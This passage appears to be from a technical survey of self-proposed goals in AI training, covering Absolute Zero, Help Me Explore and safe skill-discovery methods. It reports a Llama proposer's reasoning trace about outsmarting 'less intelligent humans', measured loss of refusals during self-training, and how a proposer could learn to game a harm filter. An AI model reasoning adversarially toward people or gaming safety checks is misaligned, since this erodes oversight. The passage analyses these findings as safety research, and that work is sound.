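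Proposals can also include ordinary sentences on any subject, as long as the code around them runs. Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on the message in induction problems, and after the initial set of examples they leave the comments in programs untouched.

### The proposer's reward

The solver attempts each new problem eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

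r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

| Successful attempts | Solve rate s | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

The highest possible reward is 0.875, for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts. Aiming for such problems is risky, however, because the proposer gets no reward if the solver fails all eight. If the solver's true chance of success is q and its attempts are independent, the expected reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸. At q = 0.05 this is only 0.29, because the solver fails all eight attempts about two times in three. The expected reward peaks at about 0.65 when q is about 0.26, so the proposer has to find harder problems as the solver improves.

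A proposal that fails the checks counts as badly formatted, and the proposer loses 1 point, so the checks shape later proposals as well as block bad ones. The reward does not depend on what a problem is about. The proposer earns the same for a program that sorts a list of names as for one that finds the quickest order in which to guess passwords, if the two are equally hard.

### Benchmark results in 2025

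Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, all written by people. The table gives average percentage scores before and after training. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
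| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The trained 7B coder model averaged 50.4 across the two subjects, 1.8 points above the best comparable model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected. These were strong results for small models in 2025, but they are little evidence of how the method would compare with current systems.

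The format restricted the model to practising on programs, but the effects of that practice spread well beyond programming. The 7B coder improved three times as much in mathematics as in programming, whereas models trained on human-written programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

The proposer's reward contributed less than the rest of the design. When only the solver was trained and the proposer was just prompted, the 7B base model's average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8.

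### The "uh-oh moment"

The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the checks do not cover that reasoning. At training step 132, while proposing a problem, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the function should be absurdly convoluted and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying traces from the Llama model, print this one, and conclude that such training still needs oversight.

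Part of the trace follows from the prompt, which instructs the proposer to write a program whose output is hard to predict and describes the problem as an IQ test for a "test subject". A model following these instructions is trying to outsmart somebody. The remark about less intelligent humans goes further than the prompt, but a language model can produce a villainous phrase without having a plan, and the task was still to write a puzzle.

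One trace also cannot show how common such reasoning is or whether training caused it. With the published settings, the model would have written about 25,000 proposals by step 132, and a few strange ones would be unsurprising in a sample that size. To find out whether training made them more common, a researcher could give the same prompts to the original and trained Llama models and count the worrying traces from each. The printed trace does show that a proposer can keep to the format while reasoning about things outside it.

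### Safety before and after training

Better evidence comes from giving models harmful requests before and after they train on their own problems. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with the Absolute Zero models built on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Their tests included HarmBench (400 harmful requests) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,000). They also gave the coder models RedCode-Gen (160 instructions to write malicious software). Other language models judged the answers. Safety scores fell for every model after training.

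Shao and colleagues then repeated the training themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps, running HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers gradually declined during training. They report that safety declined even when the problems the model wrote contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter that removed harmful problems would not have prevented the decline.

The researchers also tried to reverse the drop in safe answers with a short round of safety training afterwards. This raised the 7B base model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

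The cause of these results is uncertain. The starting models had not had the full refusal training that chat assistants get, so they had less safety behaviour to lose. A weak model may also give a muddled answer to a harmful request, which a judge could mark as safe. Training that makes the model more competent would then lower its safety score without changing how often it refuses.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, largely answered both doubts by starting from models that already refused almost every harmful request. They trained three small chat models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, another method that uses self-generated problems, and measured refusals on 520 harmful requests. Under both methods, refusal rates fell from between 96% and 99% to roughly 70–75%, with much of the loss in the first 200 steps. They give exact figures for EVOL-RL:

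| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.22% | 72.13% |

It is less clear that self-set problems caused the loss of safety. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on harmless material also weakened safety, so human-written problems might have done the same. One could test this by training a matching model on human-written problems for the same number of steps and comparing the two models' refusals. If refusals fell equally in both, the cause would be the extra training, though a designer would still have to deal with the loss.

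Related evidence comes from agents that change something other than the model's parameters. *SEABench* (2026) tested self-evolving agents, which modify themselves as they work, and unmodified agents in 3,435 attempts each. It recorded 1,105 safety failures (32%) for the self-evolving agents and 833 (24%) for the unmodified ones, although the benchmark looks for situations that cause trouble and, by the paper's own account, its cases may not be representative. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines agents that store experience from web and household tasks in a memory. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent of this kind and found that its refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4% once it had a memory of past work. Deleting such a memory is much easier than finding and undoing a change spread across billions of parameters.

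### Protecting refusals during training

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of preventing the loss. One adds a safety reward, in which a second model scores the answers during training and penalises unsafe ones. This preserved some of the refusals but reduced the gains in reasoning.

The other, which they call circuit anchoring, works on the model's internal activity. The researchers first break this activity down into features, which are recurring patterns, and find those that make a refusal more likely when the model reads a harmful request. These amount to 1.2–1.8% of the total. During training, the model then maximises

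L_evol − λ · L_anchor,

where L_evol is the usual training objective, L_anchor measures how far the chosen features have moved from their original activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Refusals stayed above 95% with both training methods, and reasoning improved about as much as without the penalty. The researchers report the same level of refusals for a 9B model and for runs of up to 5,000 steps.

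Anchoring may make a model too cautious. The researchers mention that λ = 0.8 kept refusals of harmless requests below 18%, but a rate close to that limit would annoy most users. Elsewhere they give λ as 0.1, so it is hard to tell how often the model refused harmless requests in the main results. The chosen features also explain only part of the behaviour, since the Llama model still refused 48.7% of harmful requests when the researchers switched them off. A high refusal rate also would not rule out other changes, such as more traces like the one from step 132.

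### Limits on practice and limits on behaviour

A problem format can limit what an agent practises without limiting what the trained model later says or does. For the kitchen robot, the two limits are nearly the same, because its policy accepts only the 15 goals left in its goal space. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text. Even if it sees only short programs during training, a user can later ask it for a poem or a phishing email, and the same parameters produce the answer. Each training step adjusts those parameters to solve programs better, and the format does not prevent the adjustments from changing the model's other behaviour.

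Designers often add a penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues left this penalty out. Adding it might preserve more of the model's original behaviour, though it could slow the gains in reasoning. Like anchoring, it would restrict how the model changes without restricting which problems it sets itself.

### Exact checks and judgements of value

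The argument for restricting the format is that the interpreter's checks are exact, unlike judgements of value. Comparing two numbers in Python avoids the misjudgements that ChatGPT made in LMA3. Zhao and colleagues argue that this feedback also helps to stop a model from gaming its judge, a problem that OMNI predicts for learned ratings of interest.

Gaming would be a serious problem if a designer added a filter for harmful problems to the same loop. Suppose the filter initially catches 90% of harmful problems, and the proposer loses 1 point for each one caught but can expect up to 0.65 points for each one missed. Training would then favour the kinds of harmful problem that the filter misses, so the share it catches would fall below 90%. An exact check that tests the property the designer cares about has no such misses to exploit.

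Few questions about harm can be checked by running code. The interpreter can confirm that the password program gives the same output twice, but whether a model should practise guessing passwords depends on who will use it and for what. The harm in the finished model's answers depends on the same things, so somebody has to judge them. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests on every updated version before use and keeping an earlier version to return to. The judges in those tests will also make mistakes, but the model has less chance to learn to exploit those mistakes if its training never rewards it for passing the tests.

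## A teacher who proposes goals: the Help Me Explore experiments

The proposer in Absolute Zero earns reward for posing problems of the right difficulty, whether or not anyone wants them solved. Another option is to let someone outside the agent propose some of its goals. *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a simulated robot arm and five blocks. The agent chose its own goals in some episodes, and in others a social partner suggested goals at the edge of what the agent had already done. The social partner in IMAGINE only describes results.

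### Blocks, relations and a map

The agent, GANGSTR, represents an arrangement of blocks by three yes-or-no facts about each pair: whether the two are close together, whether the first is above the second, and whether the second is above the first. Five blocks make ten pairs, so a goal is a list of 30 facts. There are 2³⁰ such lists, about a billion, but most describe something impossible, such as two blocks that are each above the other. The arm can build arrangements that match about 70,000 of them, but the agent is not told which ones. Every episode starts with no blocks stacked.

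As it practises, the agent builds a map of the arrangements it has reached. An arrow joins two arrangements if moving one block turns the first into the second, and each arrow carries an estimate of how often the agent succeeds at that move. To reach a distant goal, the agent finds a route across the map and treats each arrangement on the way as a sub-goal. It estimates a route's success rate by multiplying the estimates along it. A two-move route with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.45, while a three-move route at 0.9 per move scores 0.73, so the longer route is more likely to succeed.

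The partner is a program with its own map of block arrangements. The researchers built the map by moving blocks one at a time around a simulated grid and recording each new arrangement. The program also keeps a list of the arrangements the agent has reached. It can compare the list with the map to find a "frontier goal", an arrangement the agent has reached that is next to one it hasn't, and a "beyond goal", the neighbour it hasn't reached.

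### From three blocks to four

Suppose the agent can stack blocks A, B and C, but has never put D on top. A social episode then goes as follows:

1. The partner proposes the three-block stack, because its map shows an unknown four-block stack one move away.
2. The agent plans a route and builds the stack. If it fails, the partner goes no further.
3. If the stack stands, the partner proposes the four-block stack. The agent starts with three blocks already in place and only has to add D.
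4. If D falls off, the agent stores the two goals as a pair.

In later episodes without the partner, the agent is equally likely to choose from the arrangements it has reached or from the stored pairs. If it draws this pair, it rebuilds the three-block stack and tries to add D again. The researchers call this internalisation. Once D stays on, the agent adds the four-block stack to its map, and the partner can use it as the frontier goal for a stack of five.

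An agent on its own rarely gets this chance. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to stack three of the five blocks. If the agent knows 4,000 arrangements and picks among them uniformly at random, it will choose a three-block stack in 1.5% of episodes. Even then, nothing prompts it to add another block.

### What the proposals added

Akakzia and colleagues tested the agents on 11 types of structure and varied the share of episodes with a social partner from 0% to 100%. Every agent with a partner outperformed the agent without one by more than 30%. A share of 0.1% made a significant difference, and at 0.2%, or one episode in 500, the agent discovered every type of structure. Agents at 5% or 20% learned faster than agents at 100%.

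| Structure | No partner | Partner in 0.2% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Stack of two; pyramid of three | Learned | Learned |
| Two stacks of two; pyramid beside a stack of two | Reached but not mastered | Learned |
| Stack of four; stack of five | Never reached | Learned |

The middle row suggests that the partner helps the agent reach goals reliably as well as discover them. The agent had built two stacks of two by itself, but it did so reliably only after the partner began to propose the intermediate step first.

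Rehearsal mattered most when few episodes were social. Agents that forgot their failed proposals struggled when 0.2% of episodes were social, but at 20% they only took longer to catch up with the others. The agents that rehearsed used up the partner's frontier goals about 30% of the way through training and then continued alone.

Choosing goals by learning progress was no substitute for the partner, even when the researchers helped the agent by sorting its known goals into the 11 test types. The agent still chooses only among arrangements it has already reached. It also neglects three-block stacks once it has mastered them, because practicing them brings no more progress, even though a three-block stack is the step before a stack of four.

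Proposals help less when the agent would find the goals by chance. In his doctoral thesis, *Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents*, Akakzia (2022) gave other simulated robots goals drawn at random from the whole goal space. When a robot had to move a block to a target position, its success rate on such goals was 63% if it trained without them and 99% if they made up half of its training goals. Without them, the robot had mostly practised positions at table height. The random goals made no significant difference for a robot hand holding an egg-shaped object, which turns whenever the fingers move.

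### An agent that asks for help

In the thesis, Akakzia also let GANGSTR decide when to call the partner. Its probability of asking is

f = exp(−β · L),

where L is the average learning progress over all the goals it knows and β is a number that the designer sets. If progress stops, L is 0 and the agent always asks. With β = 50, an average progress of 0.02 gives a probability of 37%, and 0.1 gives less than 1%. A larger β therefore makes the agent wait until it is more thoroughly stuck. The table shows average success over ten types of structure.

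| Version | Share of social episodes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No partner | 0% | 75% |
| β = 200 | 0.001% | 72% |
| β = 100 | 0.5% | 87% |
| β = 50 | 7% | 93% |
| β = 20 | 52% | 92% |
| Partner in every episode | 100% | 81% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because the partner in that version used a much larger map. The timing of the requests seems to have mattered little, since agents that called the partner at random in about 7–9% of episodes scored 91–92%.

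### The zone of proximal development

Akakzia and colleagues took the idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He defined the zone of proximal development as the distance between the problems a child can solve alone and those the child can solve with an adult's guidance or "in collaboration with more capable peers" (quoted in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, 2024). The zone moves as the child learns. Education researchers call this kind of help scaffolding. The tutor helps only with what the learner cannot yet do, so that the learner eventually needs no help.

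In Help Me Explore, the zone is whatever lies one move beyond an arrangement the agent has reached. This measure is rough because, as Akakzia points out, the agent may have reached an arrangement once by luck and be unable to get back to it.

Internalisation is also a term from Vygotsky, who held that children turn the guidance they receive into speech addressed to themselves, and use it to plan. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared children, adults and artificial agents in the game Crafter, and found preliminary evidence that saying goals aloud may help children explore. GANGSTR internalises guidance in a much simpler way. It repeats proposals it has received but cannot work out what its partner would propose in a new situation.

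### What the partner leaves open

Scaffolding changes which goals the agent meets and in what order, without ruling any out. The test results in the thesis show that the agent can also learn goals its partner never proposes. Except in the version with constant help, the partner's map held only 321 arrangements: the blocks unstacked, and every single stack of two, three, four or five (1 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120). It contained no pyramids or pairs of stacks, which made up four of the ten test types. The agent with β = 50 averaged 93% over all ten. Even if it scored 100% on the other six, it must have averaged at least (9.3 − 6)/4, or 82.5%, on those four.

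Akakzia also measured how many arrangements the agents had reached by the end of training, out of a wider map of 12,666 that includes the 321. Based on his percentages, the agent with β = 20 had reached about 2,660, of which only about 320 were on the partner's list. The agent without a partner had reached about 1,770. The agent that had help with the listed goals therefore also reached several hundred more unlisted ones. During training, the agent achieved some structures only with help, including an unlisted one, a stack of three beside a stack of two.

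As with the sentences removed from IMAGINE's list, leaving a goal off the partner's list will not reliably keep the agent from learning it. If we want the agent to build stacks of four blocks but not five, the partner can stop proposing goals at four, but by then the agent is only one block away from the unwanted goal. Leaving out a goal works only while the agent can't find it by exploring alone, and each skill the partner teaches makes the agent better at exploring.

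Internalisation can also prolong a mistake. Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot proposes "heat the towel" by accident. If the robot fails, it stores the goal and may practise it when the owner is out. The published procedure gives a partner no way to withdraw a proposal, so a designer would have to add one or put a filter between the memory and the policy.

A partner also needs information about which goals are within reach and which are worth reaching. In these experiments, the designers gave the partner a map to judge which goals are within reach. They indicated which goals are worth reaching only by choosing what to put on the map, and the partner treats every unknown neighbour on it as equally worth learning. A program can learn to judge which goals are within reach without a map, as Absolute Zero's proposer does. In *Learning with AMIGo* (2020), a neural network proposes goals to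 a student and receives a reward for a goal only if the student takes at least a certain number of steps to reach it. Both networks also receive a reward when the student solves a task that the designer set, and this task is the teaching network's only source of information about what a goal is worth.

### Teachable agents and human teachers

Sigaud and colleagues propose to build agents that learn through guided play, in which a tutor intervenes in a child's own discoveries to make them more fruitful. They place guided play between free play and direct instruction, and cite education research that finds it more effective than either. Their checklist for such teachable autotelic agents has 19 features, and they credit Help Me Explore and GANGSTR with 11 in full. One of the 11 is a model of the tutor, which seems generous because the agent only stores the tutor's proposals. Sigaud, Akakzia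 and Colas worked on both the checklist paper and the Help Me Explore paper.

The missing features include proficiency in language, learning by watching others, and inferring what a teacher means. Inferring what a teacher means matters for limits because a person who asks for a tower usually also wants the glass beside it left standing, a condition that GANGSTR's goals cannot express. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), an artificial tutor demonstrates a goal instead of stating it. The learner is rewarded for guessing the tutor's goal correctly and then achieving it. The same skill could help an agent infer conditions that nobody states.

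GANGSTR also has to pursue whatever the partner proposes once it has asked for a goal. Akakzia would like agents to be able to ignore proposals that are irrelevant to their learning. That would give them more autonomy, but it would make the partner less able to limit them, because they could also ignore proposals meant to draw them away from something harmful.

The partner in all these experiments was a program, and a person would have to do a lot of work to replace it. In the thesis version, they would have to specify 35 facts for each goal. Akakzia suggests letting the person give partial goals or ordinary sentences such as "build a pyramid", which the agent would turn into complete arrangements. He notes that 0.5% of training is still 1,200 episodes. At one minute per episode, that would take a person 20 hours, and the 7% that gave the best result would take about 280 hours.

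Studies with real people have mostly asked them for help other than proposing goals. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) used volunteers' labels to guide an agent's exploration towards a goal. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), 26 people used a joystick to show a robot how to push an object past an obstacle. To test how the robot's guidance changed their teaching, the researchers had them demonstrate the task again after the guided phase and then teach a new one. Neither study had people propose goals to an agent that also sets its own, so it remains unclear whether an ordinary person, without a complete map, could keep finding goals just beyond the agent's reach.

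### Goals for several agents at once

Some goals need two agents, which is another reason to coordinate the choice of goals. If two robots each pick at random from ten goals, they pick the same one in only a tenth of episodes, so they seldom practise goals that need both of them. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2023) studied this in simulated navigation tasks in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*. In the 2022 preprint's design, two agents choose goals independently, except in a set share of trials, from 0% to 100%, when the researchers give both the same goal. Agents that always chose independently failed to master the full range of goals, but making the group pursue the same cooperative goal was enough to fix this.

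An outside program that picks the shared goal has more control than GANGSTR's partner, since at 100% it decides everything the agents practise. Nisioti and colleagues also showed that agents can perform just as well without such a program. In their Goal-coordination game, the agents learn to communicate and settle on a common goal, driven only by their individual rewards. Without the outside program, designers lose a convenient place to limit the agents' goals. For example, two household robots could use such a game to agree to carry a sofa downstairs, whether or not the owner wants it moved.

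## Human and model judgements of learned behaviour: HaSD and FoG

When a goal can be stated, a social partner can propose it or leave it off a list. In skill discovery, however, an agent learns many distinct behaviours without a task reward and tells them apart by a code instead of a stated goal. A designer who wants to limit such an agent has no stated goal to remove and has to judge what the agent does.

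### Skills indexed by a code

The code, z, is a short list of numbers. The program draws a code at random and feeds it to the policy along with the current state, so that different codes can lead to different behaviour. Early methods trained a second network to predict the code from the states the agent visited, and rewarded the agent for correct predictions. An agent can earn this reward by standing still in a slightly different pose for each code, because the network can distinguish poses that look identical to a person.

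Later methods reward movement. A network φ turns each state into a point in the same space as the codes, and a step from state s to state s′ earns

r_diversity = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

If z is (1, 0) and a step moves the robot's point from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1.2), the step earns 0.5. Under the code (0, 1) it would earn only 0.2, so each code rewards travel in its own direction. The network could raise the reward just by stretching the space, so training caps the length of φ(s′) − φ(s) at a distance the designer defines. Two methods, LSD and METRA, define it differently. LSD uses the straight-line distance between the two states, while METRA uses the number of time steps it takes to get from one to the other.

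A stated goal comes with a test that the agent passes or fails, but a code is never completed, because moving further in its direction always earns more reward. Nobody knows what a code stands for until the agent has practised it and somebody has watched the result, so a filter on goals stated in words, like the one in AutoRT, would receive only a few numbers with no meaning attached.

The diversity reward also treats every change in the world alike, so it rewards harmful behaviour as long as the outcome is distinct. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) gives the example of a cooking robot that learns varied things to do with a kitchen knife, including harming a person.

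### Constraints fixed in advance

The most direct remedy is to list the unsafe states before training. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, did this for a simulated two-armed robot that handles a box on a table. They counted a state as unsafe if any of these conditions held:

- a joint is beyond 95% of its physical range
- a joint turns faster than 10 radians per second
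- the robot feels a contact force of 100 newtons or more
- a hand moves faster than 2 metres per second
- the box is out of the robot's reach

During training, a network called a safety critic estimates the chance that the robot will enter an unsafe state later on. The policy then maximises

Q_skill − λ(Q_safe − ε),

where Q_skill is the diversity reward the robot can expect, Q_safe is the critic's estimate and ε is the risk that the designer tolerates. The training procedure raises λ while the estimated risk is above ε and lowers it when the risk is below.

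Without the constraints, the robot kept pushing the box out of reach and pressing too hard. When Kim and colleagues used those skills for three later tasks, such as turning the box to a given angle, almost every episode broke at least one of the five conditions. With the constraints, more than 90% of episodes stayed safe, even when the robot carried out longer sequences of skills than it had in training. The robot also learned the later tasks faster with the constrained skills. The researchers suggest that ruling out unsafe behaviour left it with less to search.

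*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) uses the same kind of limit for skill discovery on physical robots, where a fall can break something. The user supplies a cost function that is zero or less in a hand-defined set of safe states and positive everywhere else. Training keeps the expected total of future costs at zero or below for every skill. How strict this limit is depends on the cost function. If every safe state has a cost of exactly 0, a single unsafe state exceeds the limit, but if safe states can have a cost of −0.1, ten of them offset an unsafe state with a cost of 1 (ignoring the discount on later costs).

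Both methods protect only against what someone has listed. For example, if the two-armed robot slowly pressed the box onto a person's hand with a force of 90 newtons, it would meet none of the five conditions.

### Preferred places: CDP

Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP) replaces the list with a person's judgements during training. The person compares two recorded stretches of behaviour and chooses the better one. CDP uses these choices to learn a score for each state, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then trains the codes to cover only the states that score at least β, a threshold the user sets. As the agent explores these states, the person judges the new behaviour and CDP updates the scores.

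In a simulated room where the preferred spot was in the top right corner, unrestricted skills spread over the whole floor, while CDP's skills all headed for the corner. Hussonnois and colleagues gave the program the true scores and complete knowledge of the room, so the test shows the effect of a correct region but not how well the program can find one. They also trained a simulated two-legged "cheetah" for which moving backwards was preferred. Its skills covered only short distances when β was low, and long distances but at similar speeds when β was high. Speeds varied most at β = 0.5.

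CDP judges where a skill goes but not how it gets there. In a later comparison by the same researchers, in a room with hazardous patches, CDP found varied and safe destinations but reached some of them by routes that the preferences disfavoured. The kitchen robot that moves the cup by sweeping the knife off the table has the same problem.

### Preferences over whole trajectories: HaSD

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) introduced HaSD, a method that extends the judgement from destinations to everything the agent does on the way. The paper's example is a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back, which most people would object to.

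HaSD learns a reward r̂(s, a) for each state and action, and assumes that a person's choices depend on the totals. For two segments of behaviour, σ¹ and σ², the probability that the person prefers the first is

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(Σ r̂(σ¹)) / [exp(Σ r̂(σ¹)) + exp(Σ r̂(σ²))],

where Σ r̂ is the sum of the learned rewards over all the steps in a segment. If the first segment totals 2 and the second totals 1, the model expects the person to choose the first 73% of the time. If the person keeps choosing the second, training lowers the rewards for the steps in the first and raises those for the steps in the second. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank items from paired comparisons.

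The agent then learns from the sum

r = α · r_human + r_diversity,

where r_human is the learned reward r̂ and α sets its weight. At first α is 0, because a robot that can only twitch gives a person nothing useful to compare. Once the agent has some varied behaviour, the questions begin, and Hussonnois and colleagues set α to 0.2 in all their HaSD experiments.

The learned reward scores one step at a time, so it can miss a fault in the order of the steps. The researchers met this problem when they tried to teach a preference for L-shaped paths. A single position cannot show whether a path has a corner, so they had to give the agent its last three positions together. A robot that must switch off the hob before wiping it would need a similar memory.

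Each new value of α normally requires more training and more labels. A second version, α-HaSD, trains one policy on five values between 0 and 1. The policy takes α as an input, so the user can choose the balance after training. At α = 0 the skills ignored the preferences, and as α rose they covered less ground and became more acceptable. The policy also worked at values between those it was trained on, such as 0.4, but failed outside that range. The researchers also warn that a negative α produces skills that go against what people want. A control for setting α therefore needs a fixed lower limit.

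### Navigation and Safety Gymnasium

The main test used a simulated circular room with four hazardous areas, where the agent starts in the middle and takes 75 steps. LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards, and passed straight through them. HaSD adds preferences to LSD's diversity reward, and its skills covered most of the safe floor while avoiding the hazards.

The researchers then checked whether the skills stayed safe when another program used them. They trained a controller to reach random goals by choosing among the skills, and rewarded it only for arriving. The controller received no information about the hazards, so any avoidance had to come from the skills. The table compares HaSD with LSD, DIAYN (the older code-guessing method), and SMERL, which finds behaviour that scores well with the judge before varying it.

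| Skills | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, no judgements | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| LSD, no judgements | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL with learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD cut the safety cost by 44% compared with LSD and lowered the success rate by one percentage point. SMERL with learned preferences was safer still, but it failed to reach almost a third of the goals because its skills covered too little of the room. HaSD's safety cost of 6.7 is still well above zero. Like other forms of shaping, HaSD made the hazards less attractive but left them reachable.

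Results were more mixed in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots and rooms for testing safe learning. The researchers used five robots, from a simple moving point to a legged "ant", in a room with hazards. The point and the racing car showed the same pattern as before. For the other three, LSD failed to learn useful skills, so it covered little ground and ran into few hazards. HaSD had to rely mostly on the human reward for these three robots, which makes them a poor test of the balance between diversity and acceptability.

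In a second room, the preference was to move a box as far as possible. With each of the five robots, HaSD moved the box to more places than LSD did. Preferences can therefore guide an agent towards something useful as well as away from a hazard.

### Who gave the labels

Nearly all the preferences in these experiments came from a program that stood in for a person. It computed a known reward for each segment and used it to choose between them. In the circular room, the reward was the distance from the start, plus the length of the latest step, minus 1 for a step in a hazardous area. The program would therefore favour a path with a hazardous step if the path gained more than 1 in total distance. In the Safety Gymnasium room with hazards, the penalty was 100.

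Hussonnois and colleagues argue for human judgement because a person can react to dangers that nobody foresaw. Experiments with a simulated judge cannot test this, because the judge's formula already specifies every danger. They do show that HaSD can recover a prewritten rule, which is necessary for handling unforeseen dangers but much easier.

The number of labels mattered a lot. The published settings allow for 1,280 comparisons in the circular room and 2,800 in Safety Gymnasium. With only 40 labels, HaSD's skills were about as unsafe as those of LSD, which had none. A shortage of labels harmed SMERL with learned preferences more than HaSD, because SMERL optimises for the judge's preferences before anything else.

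In the only test with real people, the researchers themselves were the judges. Before training, they compared pictures of paths from earlier runs, making 1,400 comparisons in an hour, or one every 2.6 seconds. A reward model built from their answers then replaced the human judge. The skills were similar to those learned with the known reward, though the results were noisier. Since the judges had designed the task and never saw the agent's new behaviour as it developed, the test is little evidence of how the method would work for an owner who supervises a robot at home. Pictures of paths are also quick to judge. A legged robot would need video, and a fault such as a hot pan held too close to a curtain might take more than 2.6 seconds to notice.

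### Naming behaviours: SRSD

Asking a person to compare behaviours is inefficient when a robot should learn several kinds. Asking whether running is better than kicking a ball, for example, makes little sense if a footballer needs both. In SRSD, the method in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), the person instead names what the robot is doing or marks it as irrelevant.

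The researchers compare how often naming questions and comparisons are useful. Suppose a random segment is irrelevant with probability p, and the relevant segments divide evenly among k kinds of behaviour. A naming question is useful with probability 1 − p, whatever k is. For a comparison, they assume that the program first picks one kind of behaviour to ask about, and that the question is useful only if the first segment shows that kind and the second does not. The probability of this is q(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)/k is the probability that a random segment shows the chosen kind.

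| Kinds of behaviour (p = 0.5) | Useful naming questions | Useful comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 19% |
| 16 | 50% | 3% |

In SRSD, part of each skill's code specifies which named behaviour the skill should show, and the agent receives more reward when a network trained on the labels recognises that behaviour. This makes the codes partly readable, so a person who sees that a code belongs to "kicking" could decide not to use it, which is impossible with HaSD's codes.

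To avoid wasting the person's time, SRSD also uses the network to choose segments that probably show something relevant. Without this step, only 2% of the labels for a simulated one-legged hopper named a relevant behaviour. With it, more than half did for every robot.

Hussonnois and colleagues tested SRSD and HaSD in a room where the agent had to learn to reach between 2 and 16 sectors. HaSD's coverage dropped noticeably with four or more sectors, while SRSD still covered them all. On four simulated walking and running robots, SRSD also did better than HaSD after further training on specific tasks, but its advantage before that training was uncertain.

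Most of these labels were simulated too. The researchers gave 400 real labels in about 20 minutes for the version with four sectors, and the resulting skills looked much like those learned from simulated labels. But the real and simulated labels differed 30% of the time, partly because people accepted paths that ended just outside a sector and the formula did not. HaSD's simulated judge could differ from real people in the same way.

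The label "irrelevant" also covers both harmless and dangerous behaviour, so a robot that sits down and a robot that falls down the stairs would receive the same label. Whether the named behaviours are acceptable depends on the judgement of the person who names them. SRSD's cheetah learned backflips because the task list included them, whereas flips count as damage to avoid in the next two methods.

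### Judging from videos: DoDont

In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) conveyed their judgement through examples. Their system, DoDont, usually starts from eight videos, four of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable. A classifier learns to score pairs of neighbouring frames near 1 if they come from the desirable videos and near 0 if they come from the undesirable ones. DoDont then multiplies METRA's diversity reward by this score.

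A simulated four-legged robot learned to run upright when it was trained with videos of running as good examples and random movements as bad ones. With METRA alone, it mostly learned to roll. The robot ran in every direction even though the videos showed only a few, so the videos restricted how it moved without making it copy particular paths.

Kim and colleagues also tried adding the classifier's output to the diversity reward, as HaSD does with its human reward. In a test where one side of the track was hazardous, every version that added the two did worse than the one that multiplied them. They concede that addition might do as well with carefully tuned weights.

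### A foundation model as judge: FoG

DoDont still needs somebody to make the videos. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, replaced them with a written description. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can apply to many tasks, such as ChatGPT. In their method, FoG, it gives each state a score f between 0 and 1, and the agent's reward is

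r = f(s′) · r_diversity.

In most of their experiments, f is 1 for an acceptable state and 0 for an unacceptable one.

When the simulator provides exact positions and angles, ChatGPT or Claude writes the score as a short program. For the cheetah, the program checks whether the body has tilted more than 90 degrees. A person can read this rule before training starts. The cheetah learned not to roll over when trained with the rule, but rolled over more than half the time under METRA.

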